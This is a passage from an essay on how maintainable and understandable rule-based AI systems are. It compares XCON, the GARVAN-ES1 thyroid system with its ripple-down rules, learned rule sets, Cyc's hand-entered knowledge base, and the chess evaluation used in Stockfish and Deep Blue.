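This design helps explain how both of McDermott's conclusions can be true. The new capability was easy to add because nobody had to edit the ordinary rules. But those rules no longer accounted for everything that happened while they were running. A maintainer who wondered why R1 had put a component in an odd place might find nothing wrong with the placement rules, because a rule elsewhere had changed the facts they used. Davis and King describe this trade-off in rule systems generally.

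By 1987 XCON's rules had become seriously difficult to read. Soloway and colleagues write that the system still performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change. Half of its 6,200 rules changed each year, or about 12 every working day.

Most of that work was probably adapting XCON to new products rather than repairing it. Bench-Capon and Coenen argue that people who maintain knowledge-based systems mostly adapt them to changes in the outside world. DEC kept introducing new products, and Wright and colleagues found that some of AT&T's products changed nearly as fast. Any program for configuring DEC's computers, including a learned one, would have had to keep up with the company's catalogue. We can therefore infer little about the quality of XCON's rules from how often they changed, but the staff constantly had to predict the effects of changes.

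### What RIME changed

DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and starting to write XCON's successor in it. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), writing from outside DEC, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". They say a major difficulty with large rule bases is that the function and role of each rule are usually not well specified.

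R1 already had this weakness in 1980. McDermott could sort its rules into those that extended the configuration, those that chose the next subtask, and those that gathered information, but OPS4 treated them all alike. R1's contexts had names, but McDermott calls these names "bare symbols" with no description attached. A maintainer had to work out what a rule was for from its conditions and actions.

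Wright and colleagues say that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so the XCON project developed ways to divide the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise. A specialist then has fewer rules to learn, but still depends on colleagues to know how a change will affect the other modules.

Yen and colleagues tried a related approach in their system, CLASP. A CLASP rule can only call a named operation, such as displaying a car's status. The programmer states separately how the system should choose among the methods for carrying out that operation. If a car has low tyre pressure and low brake fluid, a system that selects one method will give only one warning. In CLASP the programmer can specify that every applicable method should run. This makes the choice visible, whereas in OPS4 a maintainer had to infer it by comparing the rules. They illustrate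 the benefits with a simple example rather than a study of maintainers at work.

The evidence for RIME is also limited. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential to make XCON easier to maintain while DEC was still writing the new version, so they could not compare several years of maintenance on two finished systems. Soloway's co-author Judy Bachant had also worked on RIME. Their paper is good evidence that XCON had become hard to change, but it doesn't establish that RIME solved the problem.

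### Naur and the knowledge of the staff

A better language may not be enough if the understanding of a program exists mainly in the people who work on it. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that, for programs in general, the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he calls a theory, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify its design, and see how best to fit in a change.

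One of Naur's two main examples is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a larger language, and the original group gave them the annotated program text, extensive design notes and personal advice. The second group still proposed patches several times that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, and ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The original group saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original group's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the later programmers' additions had made it entirely ineffective.

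Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps producing useful results. He calls rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and advises a new team to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. His evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the examples come from his own experience and that of people he knew, and the documentation in the compiler case may have been poor. Clancey did recover much of MYCIN's hidden plan from its rules, although he needed the people who wrote the rules to explain the reasons for them.

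XCON's history supports a weaker version of Naur's argument. DEC planned a group of 12 to run the program, including five to maintain and develop it. The maintainers each took about three months to become proficient in OPS5, but Polit says the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before it could take over. DEC later set up a formal training programme, with a 14-week AI course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship building expert systems. Naur also thought that new programmers had to learn by working alongside people who already had the theory.

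In October 1980, however, while the DEC group was still being trained, two of its members extended R1 to a second computer, the VAX-11/750, which had significantly different constraints. The existing rules must have helped them, since the two machines had much in common. But McDermott and his colleagues were still working on R1, and one of the two DEC employees had worked with McDermott on the incomplete orders. Because the old and new teams overlapped, the handover can't show whether DEC could have learned to maintain R1 from the rules alone.

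Naur's three abilities correspond roughly to label grounding, justification and predicting a change. He doesn't list tracing, which R1's rules supported well for anyone who could read OPS. For the other three, DEC relied heavily on engineers who knew the hardware and programmers who knew how the rules worked together.

Writing the rules by hand did force someone to acquire this knowledge. McDermott started with five or six days of instruction and two manuals, and learned the rest by asking experts what R1 had got wrong. Fitting a model to past orders would not have required anyone to learn why a large backplane can't replace the second and third small ones. But the next maintainer could take over McDermott's rules without knowing what he had learned by writing them, so DEC needed the apprenticeships.

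## The Garvan thyroid system: hand-written rules against learned ones

GARVAN-ES1, a medical program from the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, allows a more direct comparison of hand-written and learned rules than MYCIN or XCON. Researchers wrote its rules by hand, rewrote them in a different form, and then had a computer derive rules from patient records. The program added comments to thyroid test results to help general practitioners interpret them. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) lists it among the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* (Gaines and Compton, 1995) reports that it interpreted about 6,000 tests a year from 1984. The program grew to some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain.

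The thyroid gland produces two hormones, T3 and T4, and the pituitary gland releases a third, TSH, which stimulates the thyroid. Low T3 and T4 with high TSH usually mean the thyroid is underactive. But another serious illness can also lower T3 and T4 in someone with a healthy thyroid. Doctors call this the sick euthyroid state. Much of the program's work was distinguishing between causes like these.

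### The rules after five years of use

The program's rules survive in a file, *Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), and anyone can trace a decision through them. The first rules turn measurements into words, so that a TSH above 6 is "high" and one between 6 and 10 is also "borderline". Other rules combine these words into patterns, and the last rules turn the patterns into comments for the doctor.

Some of the rules are hard to take in. Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, writes that GARVAN-ES1's rules began as simple chunks of knowledge and became "very complicated and confusing" as people maintained them. Rule 22310 in the 1989 file contains 30 separate tests. It reports thyrotoxicosis, an excess of thyroid hormone, in either of two situations:

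- TSH is missing, T3 is missing or slightly low, the thyroid hormones are very high, and the patient's record shows none of seven treatments and conditions.
- The results match one of three other patterns of high hormones, and the record does not suggest thyroxine treatment, a tumour or surgery. One of the patterns counts only if the record also mentions an overactive thyroid or drugs for it.

A final clause blocks the comment if total T4 and a measure called T4U are both low. The file contains no explanation of this clause, but it does include a check that the free thyroxine index equals total T4 divided by T4U. A very low T4U can therefore make the index look high in a patient without excess hormone, so the clause probably prevents a false alarm. A reader with some medical knowledge can work this out. Five other rules carry the note "possibly wrong see ken", and a maintainer had to ask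 Ken about those.

The labels are less reliable than they look. The program marked patients as "sick" if the doctor's notes contained words such as "fever" or "stroke", but also if they were over 70 or came from one of two referral sources. It marked patients as pregnant if the notes contained fragments such as "preg", or if they were women of childbearing age from another source, presumably a maternity hospital. The rule for an underactive thyroid makes an exception for notes containing "not hypothyroid", but the pregnancy rule has no such exception, so the program would apparently mark a patient as pregnant if the notes said "not pregnant".

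Reading the file also reveals mistakes. One condition in rule 10550 requires the FT4 test result to be both missing and normal, which is impossible. The author probably meant the second FT4 to be TT4 (total T4). The mistake does no harm, because rule 10540 already covers the intended cases. But a maintainer who narrowed rule 10540 might wrongly assume that rule 10550 would still catch those cases.

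Errors like this can survive for a long time in a working system. Menzies cites a study that found numerous logical anomalies in five expert systems in use, apparently harmless because everyday cases never reached them. Weiss and Kulikowski (1990), in *Empirical Analysis and Refinement of Expert System Knowledge Bases*, deliberately damaged a rule base for computer network faults. Four random changes made no difference to its answers on 74 stored cases, and 64 changes made only eight of those answers wrong. A maintainer therefore can't conclude from a good test score that the rules are right.

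### Experts justify their decisions in context

Paul Compton, who worked on GARVAN-ES1, came to think that the trouble began when experts supplied the rules. In *Diabetes expert systems*, Compton and Jansen (1990) argue that experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the context in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but it can mislead when a programmer turns it into a general rule.

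For example, suppose a colleague suspects the sick euthyroid state because a patient's T3 and T4 are low. An expert might reply that the patient has an underactive thyroid because the TSH is high. That is a good answer, since it separates the two explanations. The expert leaves out T3 and T4 because both people already know they are low. But the rule "IF TSH is high, THEN the thyroid is underactive" will be wrong for some patients whose T3 and T4 are also high. GARVAN-ES1 had separate rules for those patients, which gave other possible causes, such as tissues that resist the hormones.

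For Compton and Jansen, a justification can be as little as a feature that favours one diagnosis over another. Clancey asked MYCIN's physicians for the medical reason behind a rule, which is a harder request, and they often could not give it. So an expert may readily justify a decision about one patient but be unable to justify the rule.

Experts can also forget what they meant. Menzies describes a study by Shaw in which geologists built knowledge bases and reviewed them 12 weeks later. One geologist understood only three-fifths of her own knowledge base, and she understood 31.2% of a colleague's and agreed with 8.3% of it. The study was small, but it is evidence against the assumption that people will keep understanding the rules they write.

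### How ripple-down rules work

Compton and Jansen's remedy was to store each rule with its context. In their method, called ripple-down rules, nobody edits a faulty rule. The expert attaches an exception, and the program considers the exception only when the faulty rule has applied. Gaines and Compton give an example from the rebuilt thyroid system, simplified here, with their diagnosis numbers replaced by the matching comments from the 1989 file:

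1. The tree starts with a default conclusion of no thyroid disorder.
2. An exception says that if T3 and the free thyroxine index are both low, the patient is in the sick euthyroid state.
3. An exception to that rule says that if TSH is high, the patient has primary hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid. An expert added it because of case 25, and the system stored that case with the rule.
4. Case 41 arrives with low T3, a low index and high TSH. The system concludes primary hypothyroidism, but the expert thinks the patient may be hypothyroid and also have another illness.
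5. The system lists the differences between case 41 and case 25. Case 41 is marked sick, has only a borderline high TSH, and is not marked as ovulatory. The doctor's notes also contained something relevant.
6. The expert picks "sick". The system adds an exception under the hypothyroidism rule: if the patient is sick, report possible hypothyroidism with another illness.

The system gives each case the conclusion of the last rule it satisfies, so the new exception can affect only patients who would otherwise have received the comment about primary hypothyroidism. Case 25 keeps its old diagnosis because that patient was not sick. If the hypothyroidism rule had not applied because TSH was not high, the expert would have added an alternative rule for the system to try next.

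In an ordinary rule system, a maintainer may have to consider every other rule before making a change. Here the maintainer knows beforehand which group of patients the change can affect. This makes the effects of a change easier to predict, but it doesn't ensure that every patient in the group gets the right answer. In the 1989 file, the comment about another illness applied only when TSH was borderline, between 6 and 10. A sick patient with a TSH of 30 got the ordinary comment about primary hypothyroidism. The new exception would change that patient's comment too, and comparing case 41 with case 25 would not reveal the change. Someone would have to notice the result and add another exception.

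In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge that the method protects earlier performance only on the stored cases. They also tried having the system warn users when a case contained a value not seen in earlier cases that followed the same path of rules. When they rebuilt 600 rules by hand with this feature, the system flagged every error, along with about 40% of cases that needed no correction. In later simulations, it missed some errors.

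### Safer to edit, harder to survey

Compton and Jansen rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with about 550 ripple-down rules, which were simpler than the original rules. An expert could add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. That is about 40 times as fast over an eight-hour day, but it probably overstates the benefit of the new format, because the first team had to work out what the system should conclude, while the rebuilders could start from the original system's answers.

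Later use supports the claim that the rules stay easy to change. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book about the method, reports that more than 800 knowledge bases use software from one company, Pacific Knowledge Systems. The largest has about 16,000 rules, more than twice as many as XCON had in 1987, and a pathologist can typically add one in a minute or two. In one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and ten or fewer in most later years. Compton owns a small share of the company, and much of the information comes from companies that sell the method.

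Ripple-down rules are also easier to use for interpreting tests than for configuring computers, the task behind XCON's maintenance burden. A thyroid case passes through the tree once, whereas in configuration one conclusion becomes a fact that other rules use. Compton and colleagues say ripple-down rules are so simple to check because their conclusions don't feed back into other rules in this way. They had only a proposal for extending the method to configuration.

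A tree of exceptions is hard to read as a whole. The rule "IF the patient is sick, THEN report possible hypothyroidism with another illness" makes sense only with the conditions above it. Richards, who reviews the method favourably, explains that a full reading has to include every condition on the path, even those that failed. In her example about animals, a rule with the single condition "black" identifies a panther, but its full conditions are that the animal does not croak, has black spots and is black. When a user asks about one case, the system shows this path, but a maintainer who wants to find every way to reach a particular diagnosis has to collect paths from all over the tree.

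The tree also keeps a record of its mistakes, because in the pure form of the method nobody deletes or changes a rule. Its shape depends on the order in which cases arrived and on which differences the expert happened to pick. In another version of Richards's example, the system had classified a spotted toad as a leopard, and the correction in effect defined a leopard as an animal with black spots whose back legs are not short. That definition correctly sorts the animals seen so far, but a zoologist would not use it to explain why an animal is a leopard.

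*Paul Compton's home page* describes using ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another program, which may be a learned model. The program's answer is the default, and the rules override it in cases where an expert has found it wrong. People can then correct a system safely, case by case, without understanding how it reaches its answers. The rebuild of GARVAN-ES1 is therefore good evidence that the new rules were safer to edit, but weaker evidence that anyone understood the whole rule base better.

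### Rules learned from the same cases

Quinlan, Compton and colleagues published an early case study of induction, the derivation of general rules from examples, in *Inductive knowledge acquisition* (1987). Notes accompanying the Garvan Institute's thyroid data describe experiments that produced decision trees for the six most common groups of comments, including hypothyroid conditions and replacement therapy. Dividing the task this way gives a reader several smaller trees to study.

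Gaines and Compton later used a program called Induct to learn ripple-down rules, so the learned rules had the same form as those the experts had written. Induct starts with the most common diagnosis among the cases it is considering and looks for a test that picks out patients with that diagnosis. It then adds further tests while they improve the rule. To judge a rule, it calculates how likely a random selection of the same size would be to do at least as well. If a fraction *p* of the cases have the diagnosis, and a rule selects *s* cases of which *c* are correct, this probability is

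*r* = Σ (from *i* = *c* to *s*) C(*s*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)^(*s* − *i*)

where C(*s*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases from *s*. Suppose a fifth of the patients have the diagnosis. A rule that selects five patients and gets all five right has *r* = 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. A broader rule that selects ten and gets seven right has *r* of about 0.00086, so Induct prefers the narrower one. Once it has settled on a rule, it repeats the procedure on the cases the rule got wrong, to find exceptions, and on the cases the rule did not cover.

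A low *r* is evidence that the rule didn't match the data by luck, but it doesn't show a medical reason for it. A real pattern in the records can still mislead, as it did in the pneumonia risk model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk.

Gaines and Compton compared hand-written and learned rules on 9,514 Garvan cases. The learning programs were trained on the first 8,000 cases, and error rates were measured on the other 1,514. The figures for the hand-built rules and for ID3, a program that learns decision trees, come from an earlier study by Mansuri and colleagues.

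| Rule base | Rules | Clauses | Errors on the 1,514 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-down rules written by an expert | 550 | 731 | 2.8% |
| ID3, from 8,000 cases | 502 | not given | 2.71% |
| Induct, from 8,000 cases | 195 | not given | 2.31% |
| Induct, from all 9,514 cases | 174 | 478 | no separate test |

The error rates correspond to about 42, 41 and 35 wrong answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference in size is much clearer, since Induct used about a third fewer clauses than the expert. It took 154 seconds and needed 174 rules to account for all 9,514 cases without an error. But its rules were longer, averaging about 2.7 clauses each, compared with 1.3 for the expert's. Gaines and Compton think the expert tended to add the smallest distinction that would fix each case. The expert was also responding to one error at a time, while Induct could analyse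 all the relevant cases together.

Weiss and Kulikowski found an even larger difference in size with another rule base. The experts' 100 rules used an average of four variables each and classified 88 of 121 cases correctly. After a program refined the rules, they classified all 121 correctly. Weiss and Kulikowski then deleted every rule and had the program start again from the cases. It produced 14 rules with 21 variables in total, about a twentieth as many as the experts' rules, and classified 107 cases correctly. But the program had learned from the same cases, and Weiss and Kulikowski say the method seems to do less well on new ones.

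A shorter rule base isn't always clearer. Gaines and Compton also compare two sets of rules for prescribing contact lenses, one with nine ordinary rules and 25 clauses, the other with five ripple-down rules and eight clauses. They call the shorter set easier to understand, but they did not test this on readers. One of the ordinary rules is that a patient with reduced tear production should not have lenses. The ripple-down set has no such rule, so a reader has to notice that "no lenses" is the default and that every rule leading to a lens requires normal tear production.

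The learned thyroid rules also depended heavily on the hand-written system. Induct used categories people had already chosen, such as "TSH high" and "sick", so any faults in those categories carried over into its rules. It also could not add a feature when the existing ones failed to separate two cases, as an expert writing ripple-down rules could. In a related study of 21,822 Garvan cases, Compton and colleagues used GARVAN-ES1 to supply the correct answers. If the 9,514 cases were labelled the same way, Induct's success shows that a much smaller set of rules could reproduce GARVAN-ES1's output on those patients, but not that the learned rules were as good as a doctor.

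Learned rules go out of date too. Gaines and Compton found that the Garvan cases changed over time. They divided 43,472 cases from about ten years into eight equal periods and learned rules from each. The rules from the first period were wrong on 4.3% of cases in the second and 12.3% in the last. Gaines and Compton connect a particularly unpredictable stretch in 1984 with new hospital procedures. Menzies, by contrast, calls GARVAN-ES1's domain static because the laboratory equipment it served did not change, and takes the system's endless maintenance as a sign that experts' knowledge is never complete.

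Retraining takes minutes, but it may leave the maintainer with an unfamiliar set of rules. Menzies cites Catlett's experiments on 11 learning problems, which compared decision trees learned from all the data with trees learned from half of it. The trees learned from all the data were on average 53% larger, while error fell by an average of only 0.97%. With ripple-down rules, a maintainer who returns after a year finds every old rule in its original place, with the new exceptions underneath.

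## Cyc: millions of hand-entered statements

Unlike the thyroid rules, which covered one kind of laboratory test, Cyc is an attempt to write down everyday knowledge about all subjects as statements in formal logic that a program can reason with. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. Its initial budget was $50 million, according to Copeland's *CYC*. In 1995 the project moved to a new company, Cycorp.

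Lenat first planned a ten-year project. His staff would start with the knowledge in 400 encyclopedia articles, plus everything a reader needs to know to understand them, and expand to about 30,000 articles by 1993. By 1990 the target had become about 100 million axioms, according to the article *Cyc*. The latest first-hand figures, from Lenat and Marcus's *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), are tens of millions of hand-written assertions and about 2,000 person-years of work. A retrospective by Yuxi Liu, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the total at about 30 million assertions and the cost at $200 million.

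### Writing common sense in logic

Many of the statements are too obvious for anyone to publish. Examples in Lenat (1995) are that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

To find such statements, Cycorp's staff read ordinary texts and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the wet thing is the horse. If "head" becomes "roof", the wet thing is the barn. A reader can only tell because horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, such as "animals have heads", and wrote it in a logical language called CycL. In standard logical notation, "people love their children" looks like this:

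(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, if a person x is a parent of y, then x loves y. Like almost every statement in Cyc, this is true only by default, and the staff can add exceptions.

One general rule can replace millions of specific statements. Cycorp would have needed about 50 million statements to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. It instead entered one rule, which assumes that two biological groups don't overlap unless one belongs to the other. But an error in such a rule can affect millions of conclusions. In another example from Lenat and Marcus, the staff generalise "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Taken literally, the general statement is false of a horse and its own leg, which share a hoof. The formal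 version presumably deals with this, but someone who read only the English could easily misjudge what the rule does.

### Microtheories

No single set of statements about everything could be consistent, because facts change and people disagree. Cyc therefore divides its statements into microtheories, which are contexts with their own assumptions. Statements within one microtheory are meant to agree with each other, but they can contradict statements in another. For example, Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and answer that there are none in its real-world context. Microtheories also keep statements short, because nobody has to begin each statement in the 2023 context with "In the year 2023".

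A microtheory can inherit from others. For example, the microtheory for Canadian professional hockey is a special case of those for Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period after 1900 and the real world. When a new statement seems to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who can assign the two to different contexts.

This makes local consistency possible, but a statement's effect then depends on where someone puts it. A maintainer has to know which contexts will inherit it, and Cyc needs further rules for combining a fact from one context with a rule from another. In 2010 Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran studied ResearchCyc, a version that Cycorp licensed to researchers, and found microtheories nested up to 50 levels deep. Every microtheory was also listed directly under the top one, which made the real hierarchy hard to see. Even a trained specialist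 could need several minutes to choose the right place for a statement.

### How Cyc answers a question

Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The program assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the person is not smiling.
2. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so the person loves her.
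3. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that she has walked.
4. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling, which contradicts the first line.

Each step follows logically, but the premises are only usually true. This matters more in long arguments, and Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If an argument relied on a hundred independent premises that were each true 99% of the time, they would all be true only about 37% of the time.

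A general theorem prover could in principle work out all such arguments from the CycL statements, but it is far too slow in practice, because one step of reasoning from the whole knowledge base could produce tens of billions of new conclusions. Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat seemed at first to think the main problem was finding correct inferences.

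Cycorp's solution was to write special-purpose reasoning modules, about 20 by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations that carry over from link to link, such as location. To show that Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to follow dozens of links, each from one place to a larger one. The module has stored the results of all such chains, so it looks up the answer in one step. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

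When Cyc receives a question, the most efficient module that can make progress on it runs first, and the process repeats on what remains. It ends when Cyc has an answer or runs out of its allotted time. The program also interrupts modules that run longer than their own estimates.

Cyc's general prover was supposed to be the last resort. Lenat says in a footnote that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so Cycorp switched it off about ten years before the paper appeared. The only effect he noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

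### Reading a proof and predicting a search

Anyone who can follow the six-step argument about the smiling parent can check it, but the steps don't show whether Cyc would find that argument, how long the search would take, or whether Cyc would choose another.

Part of the difficulty comes from logic itself. In first-order logic, which covers the smiling example, a thorough search will eventually find a proof of anything that follows from the premises, but no general method can predict how long the search will take. CycL is a higher-order language, so it can also express statements about other statements and about relations. For higher-order logic in its standard interpretation, no program can find every valid conclusion. Cycorp accepted an incomplete search so that its staff could express almost anything in CycL.

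If Cyc fails to answer a question, the cause is hard to guess. Davis (2016) writes in *Evaluating CYC* that the knowledge may be missing, the reasoning methods may be too weak, the search may take too long, or Cyc may choose an invalid answer. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, adds that Cyc needs enough rules but must also avoid "being distracted by the wrong rules", which he thinks is probably harder.

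Adding a statement to Cyc can also reverse an earlier answer. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion, but Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and generally prefers the more specific ones. Suppose it contains statements that most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, that most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, and that Fred is a Spaniard. Cyc will conclude that Fred mainly speaks Spanish at home. If someone adds that Fred lives in Vitoria, the answer changes to Basque. A maintainer can easily foresee this change in such a small example, but it is much harder to do so among tens of millions of statements.

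Cyc's answers also depend on over 150 adjustable search settings, such as the time limit and the maximum number of steps. In 2007 Cycorp found six combinations of settings that let Cyc answer almost all the test queries. This made the program easier to use, but the staff had found the combinations by experiment, much as people tune a learned model.

### The case for auditable reasoning

Lenat and Marcus argue that people should not trust an AI system with important decisions unless it can explain them. They describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer and received a convincing reference to an article that didn't exist. They write that Cyc produces a "complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" of every argument for and against an answer, including the origin of each fact and rule.

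Lenat and Marcus set a higher standard than the one MYCIN met. A doctor who kept typing WHY to MYCIN moved up towards its original goal, whereas they want repeated "why" questions to lead down to more basic knowledge. Cyc is better suited to this than MYCIN because its general statements can supply reasons for more specific ones. But the chain still ends at statements that someone simply entered, such as "people love their children", and a record of where such a statement came from is not evidence that it is true.

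Lenat and Marcus's best example comes from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Databases of patients' genomes and diseases had yielded many unreliable correlations between mutations and illnesses, and Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. In one case the chain ran from a mutation to a nearby gene, then to the protein it produced and the reaction that protein could speed up. About ten steps later it reached early-onset osteoporosis. The chain also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records. The explanation is useful because people can test it as well as read it, although Lenat and Marcus don't report how many chains passed such tests.

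The same hospital used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the program was supposed to give a clear chain of reasoning for each patient it selected.

Special-purpose modules complicate the claim of a complete trace. A reader can check a chemical equation that a module has balanced by counting atoms. Other results may be harder to check without reading the module's code, which is a hand-written program rather than a statement in CycL.

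### An outside test of the explanations

Three chemistry professors graded Cyc's explanations in a test whose results appeared in 2004. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, gave Cyc's team and two others four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The teams then translated 100 new exam questions into their own formal languages for their programs to answer. The professors graded the answers as well as the explanations.

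All three programs came close to the average human score. The professors seldom found errors in Cycorp's explanations but found them the hardest to understand. Cyc could explain every detail, so routine arithmetic obscured the important chemistry, and some explanations ran to more than 16 pages. The best-rated explanations came from a team at SRI International, a research institute, whose engineers had written templates that determined which parts of a proof to show and how to word them. A complete trace may therefore be harder to understand than an edited one.

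Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as its rivals', but this gave it no measurable advantage. After the exam, the teams improved their programs and ran the questions again. Cycorp's program took about 27 hours, while the other two took 9 minutes and 30 minutes.

The test is old, covered only a small part of chemistry, and used an open version of Cyc with some additions. Cycorp later improved how it filtered explanations. Still, outsiders have marked few comparable tests of Cyc.

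### What closed ownership hides

Davis and Marcus wrote in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had achieved, because nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Marcus's later paper with Lenat describes Cyc's methods but does not include such an evaluation. Davis reports that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure and that few people outside the company had used it. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus quotes one exception, a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades and who considered Cyc the most expressive of the large knowledge bases.

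Liu also concludes that Cyc failed, chiefly because it never began to learn by reading, as Lenat had repeatedly predicted it would. Cyc could still have been easy to understand, but this is hard to judge, mainly because outsiders have limited access to it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research possibly because it was closed. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc, its free version, in 2017.

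Even Cyc's contents are uncertain. Lenat and Marcus say that almost all of its assertions are general rules of thumb, whereas Davis says that the roughly two million facts in the last OpenCyc release mostly place things in categories. Both could be right, since OpenCyc was only a small part of Cyc. But 30 million assertions in 2,000 person-years is seven or eight per working hour, and the team had once estimated that a single rule would take 80 minutes. So many of the assertions were probably much simpler than the rule about parents and children, or were entered with a lot of help from software.

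Consistency is just as hard to assess. Because people wrote the assertions, Davis presumes that nearly all of them are true. But he suspects that different people sometimes used the same symbol in slightly different senses, so two assertions might each be true only in the sense its writer intended. This would be a failure of label grounding, but finding it would take a very careful analysis. Some former employees, writing anonymously online, described duplication in the software. One reported spending whole days looking through systems that did much the same job, written 20 years apart, with no indication of which still worked. Outsiders can't tell how typical this was.

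Cyc also seems to have depended heavily on experienced staff. Davis had heard that newcomers found it hard to use and even harder to inspect. Lenat and Marcus say that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent. According to another anonymous former employee, Lenat sometimes didn't understand why a task was difficult, because Cyc no longer worked the way he thought it did. The former employee said that Lenat expected Cyc to derive answers from general principles, but programmers with a deadline would hand-write algorithms to produce them. If this unverified account is true, even Cyc's founder could not reliably predict what it would do.

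Davis proposed that four or five outside experts study Cyc over about two years with help from Cycorp. They would examine a few subject areas closely, measure the work needed to add missing knowledge, and see how easily recent graduates learned to use the system. He also wanted Cycorp to publish how it checked that a new fact had not damaged old answers. Those checks would show how well Cycorp's staff could predict the effects of a change, and nothing in Cyc's design prevents Cycorp from publishing them.

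## Chess programs: hand-written and learned evaluation

The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess program, publish the kind of checks on changes that Davis wanted from Cycorp. Stockfish also allows an unusually direct comparison of hand-written and learned evaluation, because in 2020 the volunteers added a small neural network that did the same job as the program's hand-written scoring formula. They deleted the formula in 2023.

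Programs like Stockfish have two main parts. The search tries out moves, replies to those moves, and so on. The evaluation scores each position the search reaches, estimating which side is better off and by how much.

### Scoring a position by hand

For decades, most evaluations were weighted sums of features that people could name:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *wₙfₙ*

Each feature *f* measures a difference between White and Black, such as the number of pawns, and each weight *w* sets how much that difference counts, usually in units of one pawn. Stockfish 8, an older version with a hand-written evaluation, had terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and several other things. It scored each term once for the middlegame and once for the endgame, then blended the two according to how far the game had progressed. Here is a much smaller formula of the same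 kind, with invented weights:

| Term | White minus Black | Middlegame weight | Endgame weight | Middlegame score | Endgame score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | +1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | +1.00 | +1.20 |
| Pair of bishops | −1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Squares the pieces can reach | +5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Pawns sheltering the king | −2 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Total | | | | +0.30 | +0.90 |

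Halfway between the two phases, the program would average the totals and give White an advantage of 0.60 pawns. A reader can see that White's exposed king lowers the middlegame total by 0.60, and that halving the weight for shelter would raise that total from 0.30 to 0.60.

Deep Blue applied the same principle on a much larger scale. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built it, explain in *Deep Blue* (2002) that its evaluation recognised about 8,000 features, some as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. They set most of the weights by hand and used automatic methods to check and tune some of them. According to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the designers wanted to include every evaluation term in the chess books, add terms for every known weakness of computer players, and leave room for any that appeared later. Terms from chess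 books usually come with reasons that players have debated for years, but the only justification for a term that stops a machine from repeating a blunder may be the blunder itself, as with Teitelman's patches to the missionaries program.

### Why readable terms don't explain a move

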